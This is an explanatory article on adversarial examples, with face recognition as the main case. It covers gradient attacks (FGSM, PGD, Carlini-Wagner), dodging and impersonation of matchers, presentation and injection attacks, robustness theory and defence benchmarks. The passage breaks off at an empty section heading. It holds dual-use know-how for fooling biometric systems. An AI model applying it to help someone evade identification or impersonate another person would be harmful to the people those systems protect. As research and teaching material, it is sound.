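# Adversarial examples and the robustness of deployed vision systems, with face recognition as the main case

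## How image classifiers and face recognition work, and where they can be attacked

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The altered image may look unchanged to a person. Researchers have studied adversarial examples mainly in image classifiers, which sort images into categories, and in face recognition, which police forces, border agencies, phone makers and venue operators use to check or discover who someone is. In face recognition, a wrong answer can let a person through a gate under someone else's identity or keep a wanted person from turning up in a search.

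### Images, scores and gradients

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. An image h pixels high and w pixels wide therefore has 3hw numbers. A face cropped to 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face models, has 37,632. Most image files store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale these levels to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step an 8-bit file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004.

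A classifier is a function that turns the list of numbers representing an image into scores, one for each category. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the standard definition, in which the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier assigns the category with the highest score. Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, with a boundary wherever the two highest scores tie. An image near a boundary needs only a small change to get a different label.

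An attacker can use the gradient to find which changes to an image will raise a score. If raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "ostrich" by 0.002, the slope for that number is 0.2. The gradient is the list of all 37,632 slopes, one for each number in the image, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Developers train a model by computing the gradient with respect to its weights, the model's internal numbers, and adjusting them. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, can also compute this second gradient with little computation. From one run, the attacker learns whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

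### The formal definition, and how to measure a small change

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier assigns to an image x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two images. An adversarial example for x, within a budget ε (epsilon), is an image x′ such that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

with every value of x′ still between 0 and 1, so that it remains a valid image. The definition makes sense only if the classifier had x right to begin with, and if no change within ε alters what the picture really shows. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do. It is targeted if the attacker wants a particular label t, so that f(x′) = t. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term, posed the targeted problem the other way round: fix the wrong label first, then find the smallest change that produces it.

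Whether an altered image counts as close to the original depends on the distance measure, and most research uses one of three. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. These measures can rank the same alterations differently, as a calculation for the 112 by 112 face crop shows.

| Alteration | Largest change (L∞) | Root of summed squares (L2) | Pixels changed (L0) |
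|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 8/255 | 0.03 | 6.1 | 12,544 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Every value in a 20 by 20 square shifts by 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 400 |

An L∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice in experiments, allows the faint change to the whole picture but forbids the single white pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L∞ because a classifier should not change its answer when no value moves by more than the sensor or file format would discard anyway. Attacks exist under all three measures. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a Google image classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the last bit of each pixel. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reports that strongly changing one randomly chosen pixel often fooled classifiers on low-resolution images after a few tries, while high-resolution images took about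 50 pixels.

Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. A small ε is a proxy for a change that people wouldn't notice, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, a study of attacks on face recognition, that such systems typically run without a human observer. At an unstaffed gate, a conspicuous pattern may work as well as an invisible one.

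### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks, the many-layered models that had recently taken over image recognition, can label an image correctly and still mislabel a nearly identical one. Researchers had commonly assumed that a network that was right about an image would also be right about everything very close to it. For every image they tried, on several networks, the researchers found a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. In their best-known demonstration, they took randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and altered each until AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

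Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. In tests on handwritten digits, noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left half the images correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the space of images that random sampling almost never hits but a directed search easily finds. Goodfellow and colleagues later attributed the errors to many tiny changes that add up. A good score on ordinary test photographs is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when someone is searching for its errors.

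The researchers also found that an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, a property now called transfer. They wrote that a "relatively large fraction" carried over, though the rates varied widely. In a test of two small digit-reading networks, images made against the smaller one misled the larger in 6.6% of cases, and images made against the larger misled the smaller in 20.3%, while stronger random noise misled neither.

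*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the basic idea behind adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a filter without spoiling the message.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can see the model's design and weights, and so can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. That attacker can send many queries and learn from the answers, or build the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows what kind of model it is but not its trained weights. They also warn against taking "black-box" too literally, since anyone attacking a face recognition system knows that its input is pixels and that its developers trained it on faces.

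Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, doubt that attackers have white-box access in the real world, since developers usually keep their weights private. White-box results are still useful because, as Biggio and Roli explain, they give a worst case against which to judge a system. Some weights are also public. Training a strong face model takes millions of photographs and a great deal of computing, so, as Wang and colleagues note, large companies often train the models that others use. If an operator has built on a public model, the attacker can download the same one.

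Unlike ordinary classifiers, a face recognition system also has a secret list of enrolled people. Wang and colleagues count knowledge of that list separately from knowledge of the network. An attacker who has the list can look for the enrolled person who is easiest to imitate.

### The face recognition pipeline

A face recognition system first detects the face in the picture and locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It then aligns the face by rotating and rescaling the crop so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite FaceNet, a Google model, whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, which removed two-thirds of the errors. Next, a neural network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training places the embeddings of one person's photographs close together and those of different people far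 apart. Finally, the system computes a similarity score s between the embedding of the new photograph, called the probe, and that of a stored one, and declares a match if s reaches a threshold T.

Unlike the classifier above, the embedding network has no fixed set of labels, so an operator can enrol a new person without retraining it. The attacker now tries to push a single number, s, above or below T, rather than push an image across a boundary between categories, and can follow the gradient of s just as before.

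Developers usually set the threshold T based on the false match rate they are willing to accept. Raising T produces fewer false matches and more misses. The scale of the scores is arbitrary. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the main public tests of face recognition. Its guide *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions products that score from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000, and states that no such score is a probability of a match.

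### Verification and identification

Verification compares a face with one claimed identity. Suppose a passport gate scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1 and accepts a match at a threshold of 0.60. It admits the rightful holder, who scores 0.83 against the passport portrait, and rejects a stranger with the same passport, who scores 0.21. If the threshold corresponds to a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the default in NIST's one-to-one test according to the trade publication Biometric Update, and a million strangers each tried somebody else's passport once, about one would get through.

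Identification searches for a face among many. Let a stadium use the same matcher and the same threshold to compare each visitor with a gallery, or enrolled list, of N banned people. An innocent visitor escapes a false alarm only if all N comparisons fall below the threshold. The chance of at least one false match, which NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* terms the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is

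FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

or roughly N × FMR while that product stays small. With an FMR of one in a million, and 10,000 visitors who are all innocent, the formula gives the following.

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false alarm per visitor | False alarms among 10,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.9% | nearly all |

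The matcher is equally good in every row. NIST adds that the formula fails for a significant minority of algorithms, some of which adjust their scores so that the false alarm rate stays level as the gallery grows. With the rest, the operator of a large gallery has to set a far stricter threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported NIST searches of a gallery of 12 million people. Holding false alarms to 0.25% of searches there implied an FMR of about one in 5 billion. Strictness has a price, too. When they allowed only one false alarm per thousand searches, the two most accurate algorithms still missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery. (NIST has since split the programme in two, as NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page explains: FRTE for recognition and FATE for the analysis of face images.)

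NIST measures all these error rates on photographs of people who were not trying to cause an error, so the rates don't limit how often someone could cause errors by computing changes to an image.

### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging means altering a face or its image so that the system fails to recognise the person. The similarity score s falls below the threshold T even though both photographs show the same person. Impersonation means getting recognised as someone else, so that s reaches T even though the photographs show different people.

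Impersonation is useful to an attacker who wants something an enrolled person is entitled to. A thief with a stolen phone has to match its owner, but a stowaway at a boarding gate that searches the whole passenger list, one of NIST's examples, can match anyone on it. The stowaway's task is easier, and it gets easier as the list grows. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews evidence that larger galleries of enrolled faces contain closer lookalikes, and an attacker who already resembles an enrolled person needs a smaller change to match them.

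Dodging appeals to people a system is looking for, such as a banned spectator, a visa applicant whom officials refused under another name, or a suspect whose face a camera caught, and to anyone who objects to being searched for. Wang and colleagues treat hiding the face from the detector as a separate attack and explain why it often fails. A turnstile with a block list may open only after it has detected a face that is not on the list, so the banned spectator needs the system to detect a face but fail to match it to the list.

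A stricter threshold T makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Operators of very large galleries need a strict threshold to limit false alarms, so their systems are easier to dodge. In police investigations, as Grother and colleagues describe, the threshold is effectively zero and a human reviewer goes through a list of the closest candidates. To dodge such a search, a suspect must stay off the list, while an impersonator must look plausible to both the software and the reviewer.

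### The file, the stream and the scene

An attacker can change the image file itself, for instance a portrait submitted with a visa application. This gives the attacker control over every pixel, which is the setting the formal definition describes most directly. Resizing, compression and alignment may blur the changes before they reach the embedding network.

The attacker can also bypass the camera and feed false images directly into the system, which security specialists call an injection attack. Identity checks that people complete on their own phones or computers are the natural target, because the attacker controls the device. The injected video keeps its digital precision because it doesn't pass through a camera. The attacker also doesn't have to use a slightly altered picture, and could instead send a recording of the victim or a synthetic face.

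The remaining place to attack is the scene in front of the camera. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask, or glasses or a sticker with a computed pattern. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who cannot touch the system's hardware or software. They use glasses with a small infrared laser that shines into the camera lens. A computed attack must still work across changes in distance, angle and lighting, and after the camera's own processing. Wang and colleagues report that attacks designed on digital images lose much of their practicality under these conditions.

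Many presentation and injection attacks involve no adversarial example. If someone holds up a good photograph of the victim, the matcher correctly identifies the face as the victim's, but the system fails to detect that it is a photograph and not a living person. An adversarial pattern on a living face instead causes an error in the face comparison itself. Many systems have a separate check for photographs and masks, so an attacker who wears such a pattern may have to get past both that check and the matcher.

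## Theory: why small changes can alter a classifier's answer

Szegedy and colleagues had left open why a faint computed change to an image does so much more harm than heavy random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this is mostly because an image contains a great many numbers, and tiny changes to all of them, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the classifier's score.

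### Many tiny changes add up

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each value of an image x by a weight and adds up the products. Its score is w·x, where w is the list of weights. If an attacker adds a change η (eta) to the image, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose the attacker can change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so the total change is η = ε sign(w). Every product in w·η is then positive, and the score rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A larger image has more values to change, so the score can rise further for the same ε.

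A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255 in the worst direction, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If each value instead moves in a random direction, most of the movements cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, here 388, so the score moves by only about 0.015.

If the classifier chooses between two categories, the usual logistic formula turns its score into a probability. A score of 4.6 gives the right category a probability of 99%. The computed change lowers this to 21%, while the random change leaves it at 99%. The weight size of 0.01 is an assumption, and smaller weights would reduce both shifts in the score, but the ratio between the shifts stays at 388 to one as long as the weights have similar sizes. For the 112 by 112 face crop, the ratio is 194 to one.

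Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered in this way with ε = 0.25. That is a large change to each pixel, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still read them.

### The fast gradient sign method and its repeated version

Deep networks are not linear, but developers build them largely from parts that are, or nearly are, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that a network behaves roughly like a linear model in the neighbourhood of any one image. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model with weights θ is about an image x whose right label is y. For a small change η,

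J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is the linear problem again, with the gradient in the place of the weights, so the most harmful change within the budget is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

This formula is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and adds or subtracts ε from each input value to match.

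In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Ian Goodfellow explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article for a general audience, that the researchers had altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network by too little to change the 8-bit picture. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary 8-bit image would therefore have undone the attack, which matters for deployed systems. Carlini and Wagner's later attack on Inception v3 did not have this weakness, because it changed the image by whole steps of the 8-bit scale.

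A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, and in a non-linear model the gradient changes along the way. As *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains, repeating the step gains nothing against a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but against a non-linear one the first direction may not be the right one. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

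x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ].

Here L is again the loss, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. With a budget of 8, a pixel whose red value is 100 on the 0 to 255 scale may end anywhere from 92 to 108. With steps of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108, and if a fifth takes it to 110, the projection puts it back to 108. If the gradient changes sign along the way, later steps move the value in the opposite direction, which cannot happen with only one step.

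Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over images. The attacker looks for the change that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small (the outer minimum). Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, and adversarial training means training on the altered images it produces.

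The formula guarantees safety only if the inner search finds the worst case, which nobody can verify by trying every image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues instead started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. A model that withstands projected gradient descent may therefore still be fooled by an image that a better search would find.

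### Why random noise misses what an attacker finds

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned the coin-toss comparison into a theorem. Let an image lie at L2 distance ε from a classifier's boundary, and let the boundary be flat nearby. Add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image, with δ at least as large as ε. The probability that the noise carries the image across the boundary is at most

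½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The shortest path to a flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction rarely has a large component along that path. For an image with 150,528 values, random noise ten times as large as the smallest successful attack has less than a one in 10^328 chance of crossing such a boundary.

Sutton and colleagues also ran the experiment on two standard classifiers, using photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Gradient-based attacks succeeded on 94% of images with ResNet50 and 97% with VGG19. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the attack. Only 2.5% of these images changed label even once with ResNet50, and 1.4% with VGG19.

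The assumption of a flat boundary is less accurate for smaller images. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 by 32 photographs in ten categories, each with 3,072 values. For noise ten times the size of the attack, the formula implies that 2,000 tries should change the classifier's answer on at most about one image in 5,000, but the measured share was about 41%. Either the boundaries curve in around the images, or the attacks missed the shortest way across and the true distances are smaller than those recorded. Search still outperforms random noise, but at low resolution its advantage is much smaller than the theorem suggests.

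Training on noisy images doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy digits, and those networks still got 86% to 90% of adversarial digits wrong, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. Sutton and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10, where training on noise also reduced accuracy considerably. An operator who tests a camera system on grainy photographs learns almost nothing about how it would handle a pattern computed to fool it.

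### What linearity leaves unexplained

The linear account helps explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues moved images steadily along the gradient-sign direction and found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, rather than in the small scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured. Small pockets would make it odd for two networks to share adversarial examples. On the linear account, an attack depends on the direction of the change, and models trained on the same task learn similar weights and therefore share similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a linear classifier the digits that had fooled a deep network. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has stored, did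 so only 54.3% of the time.

These radial networks were also less confident when they were wrong. One misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions were hard to train, so Goodfellow and colleagues saw a trade-off between models that are easy to train and models that resist attack.

Critics have disputed this arithmetic. Dai and Gifford, whose theorem is discussed below, cite a 2016 paper by Tanay and Griffin as showing that large sums over many dimensions are neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. One problem is that the original score w·x is also a sum of n products, so a larger image may give the attacker a larger score to overcome. Linearity also does not explain why training should produce weights that respond to faint patterns.

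### Patterns that predict the label and that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the faint patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, so the classifier will learn both robust and non-robust features.

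To test this, the researchers built a training set in which only the brittle features were any use:

1. They took a classifier that they had trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training photograph they chose a new label and altered the photograph slightly until the classifier gave that label.
3. They filed the altered photograph under the new label. A person looking at the set would see a normal photograph of a dog marked "cat", and nearly every label would look wrong.
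4. They trained a fresh classifier on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the new labels at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog was labeled as a cat, for example. They repeated both with a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, reduced ImageNet |
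|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The fixed-rule result is more striking, because a classifier that had learned from the visible content would have labelled every dog a cat and scored close to zero. The alterations must therefore have carried information that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

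The same idea offers an explanation for transfer, since two models that learn from similar data will pick up similar brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. For face recognition, this would mean that an attacker can use a public model to find patterns that a private model also uses, provided the two learned from similar faces.

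The theory does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that exploit no such features. Those examples did not transfer, and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Goh's finding that a little visible information leaks into the random-label version, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy of a classifier trained on it. The main result has held up, though. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports that several research groups published responses in the journal *Distill*, and that even the initially sceptical ones eventually replicated and extended the findings. It also asks whether such features are real properties of cats and dogs or closer to artefacts, which accuracy figures cannot settle.

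### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on the mechanism. Their candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so changing one can change others. With three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, increasing one by 1 reduces each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference by slightly changing many features that hardly matter in order to change one that does. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only whether training for robustness changed superposition, which it did, so the causal evidence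 is weaker for real networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed with synthetic data that superposition alone is enough to create the vulnerability. They also use it to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the size of the region a network assigns to a category. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network gave the category at least 90% probability, and repeated this many times. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, while real photographs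 of a category varied in only about 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every image, so almost any photograph of a dog is close to an image the network would confidently call a cat.

As they had predicted, among 18 networks, those whose regions had more dimensions had lower robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack. Even in the most robust networks, most regions had far more dimensions than the photographs did, though a few came close. However, the high dimension counts may partly be a result of networks being easily fooled, rather than an explanation for it. Each search begins at random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so when a network is easily fooled, the final images are still mostly noise, which varies in every direction.

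One of their tests is relevant to face recognition because it used a similarity threshold, as face matchers do. The researchers tested CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space, and counted an image as matching a caption if the similarity of the two embeddings reached 0.6. This threshold is strict, since real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption, but the matching region still had more than 135,000 dimensions. It was just as large for a caption of random letters.

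### Limits proved for every classifier, or for most

Some researchers have tried to prove that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. They start from concentration of measure, the fact that in spaces with many dimensions, almost all of the space lies near the edge of any large region. In an ordinary cube, about 6% of the volume lies within 1% of the cube's width from a face. In a 1,000-dimensional cube, all but about two billionths of the volume does.

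Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a bound from this. Let a classifier assign less than half of all possible images to a category. Then an image drawn from that category is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the category's images, on a scale where images spread evenly over all possibilities have density 1. With an even spread, a distance of ε = 1 gives 99.3%. That distance is smaller than the 1.7 produced by changing one pixel from black to white.

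Photographs are far from evenly spread across the space of possible images. If the images of a category kept each of their 150,528 values within one half of its range, U would be 2 to the power 150,528, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε passed about 182. That is more than the typical distance between two images of pure static, which is about 158. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the images concentrate in a tiny share of the space, and that one does exist under further conditions on the data.

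Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether real pictures meet the assumption behind the inevitability theorems. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and found that the assumption fails, because each category occupies an exponentially smaller share of the space of possible images as resolution rises. Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions, both on ordinary networks and on networks designed to resist them. The extra difficulty of forcing one particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, also shrank. The researchers leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

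Dai and Gifford (2021) avoid assumptions about the data in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* by counting every possible image. They call a category interesting if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images, and their theorem covers every interesting category of every classifier. For images n pixels wide and high with h colour channels, fewer than a fraction r of the images in such a category can withstand changes to 2 + n√((h/2)·ln(2/r)) values. With r set to 1% and n to 224, each of the sizes below is enough to move at least 99% of the category's images out of it.

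| Measure of change | Sufficient size | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 634 | 0.4% of 150,528 |
| Pixels changed (L0) | 367 | 0.7% of 50,176 |
| Root of summed squares (L2) | 6.3 | About 13 pixels from black to white, or every value by about 4/255 |
| Largest change to any value (L∞) | 1 | The full range, so no limit at all |

The last row matters because the usual budget of 8/255 is measured in L∞, and the theorem does not limit robustness under that measure. Dai and Gifford also show that the bounds for values and pixels are about as tight as a universal bound can be. A classifier that only adds up an image's brightness and checks whether the total exceeds the halfway mark comes within a constant factor of those bounds, even though it recognises nothing in the image.

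*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covers the type of network that long dominated image recognition. It proves that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the network's decision, and that for typical inputs the step is about 1/√d of the image's length, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 image, that is 1/388 times an unspecified constant. The proof resembles the linear argument. The output for a given image is small, at most a. The slope there is at least C and changes by no more than C/3 nearby. Moving a distance of 2a/C downhill therefore lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

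"Most" in the title refers to untrained networks with random weights. The theorem also assumes two categories, a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function. The last assumption excludes the popular ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect that similar methods would work for it. Training might remove the weakness or make it worse, but the theorem shows that the weakness can exist before training, which the theory of brittle features cannot explain.

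### Human vision, and what follows for a deployed matcher

A theorem that holds for every classifier also holds for a person labeling images. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with a person in a room who looks at images on a monitor and gives each a label, or no label if it looks like static. A lookup system ensures that a repeated image gets the same answer. The room is a classifier, so the bounds apply to it, yet people plainly don't mistake pandas for gibbons because of a change they can't see.

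Part of the answer is that the theorem permits changes anyone would notice. Changing 367 pixels is enough to draw a thin line across a 224-pixel-wide picture more than one and a half times. Dai and Gifford's example is the outline of a parachute, which changes what a picture shows while altering very few pixels. This doesn't explain the L2 row, because a full-contrast line drawing of that size would have an L2 size of about 33, and Dai and Gifford leave that case open. The rest of the answer probably depends on which images they count. Almost every possible image is static, and by the logic of concentration, most of the images that a person would just about label "cat" are barely recognisable as cats. Sharp photographs are a negligible share of the category, so all of them could be among the 1% that resist without contradicting the theorem.

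It is harder to measure how well people resist adversarial examples than how well networks do, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. Goodfellow argued that adversarial examples transfer so readily between models that, if brains made the same mistakes, these images would work on people as optical illusions. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often tell which label a machine had given to such an image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that this agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and of possible answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle changes computed to mislead networks also sway human judgements,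 though this effect is far weaker than making a network 99.3% confident that it sees a gibbon. Human vision is the best evidence that a system can recognise images well and still resist small changes, so the vulnerability of present systems looks more like a result of how engineers build them than something unavoidable.

The universal bounds also apply unevenly to a face matcher. The images that match one enrolled person very likely make up less than half of all possible images, so they form an interesting category, and a small change to most of them is enough for dodging, where the image no longer matches. The images that match nobody may well make up more than half, in which case Dai and Gifford's theorem doesn't guarantee that an impostor can turn one of them into a match with a small change. The linear argument covers both dodging and impersonation, because the attacker can follow the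 gradient of the similarity score up as easily as down. But it assumes that the attacker can set every value in the image, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do.

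## Experiments on digital images, and the record of defences

In experiments on image files, where the attacker can set every value, an ordinary classifier's accuracy falls almost to zero. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes an undefended ResNet-50 for comparison. This model labels 76.52% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 4/255. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a copy of the leaderboard from late 2020, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0.00% when the limit is 8/255.

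### Stronger attacks on a visible model

Projected gradient descent starts from a budget and looks for the most harmful change inside it. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 starts from a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change δ that produces it, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. The Z values are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Z_t is the target label's score, and Z_other is the highest score among the other labels. If the target "ostrich" trails "dog" by 3, the second term adds 3c to the total. Once "ostrich" leads by the margin κ (kappa), the term stops falling, and the attacker can lower the total only by making the change smaller. The attacker tries several values of the constant c to find a good one.

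Using raw scores mattered because of defensive distillation, a defence whose inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its training procedure left a network with very large raw scores. If one label scores 200 and another 0, the second has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, so it gives an attacker no direction in which to change the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the raw scores, which still had a usable gradient, and succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

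AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, made strong testing routine. It runs four attacks without manual tuning, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes. One of these uses a ratio of score gaps as its loss, so multiplying all the raw scores by a constant doesn't affect it. The third looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a defended model had 58% robust accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images under ordinary projected gradient descent, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks lowered that to 52%. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications for almost all the defences in a large study.

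### Attacks without access to the model

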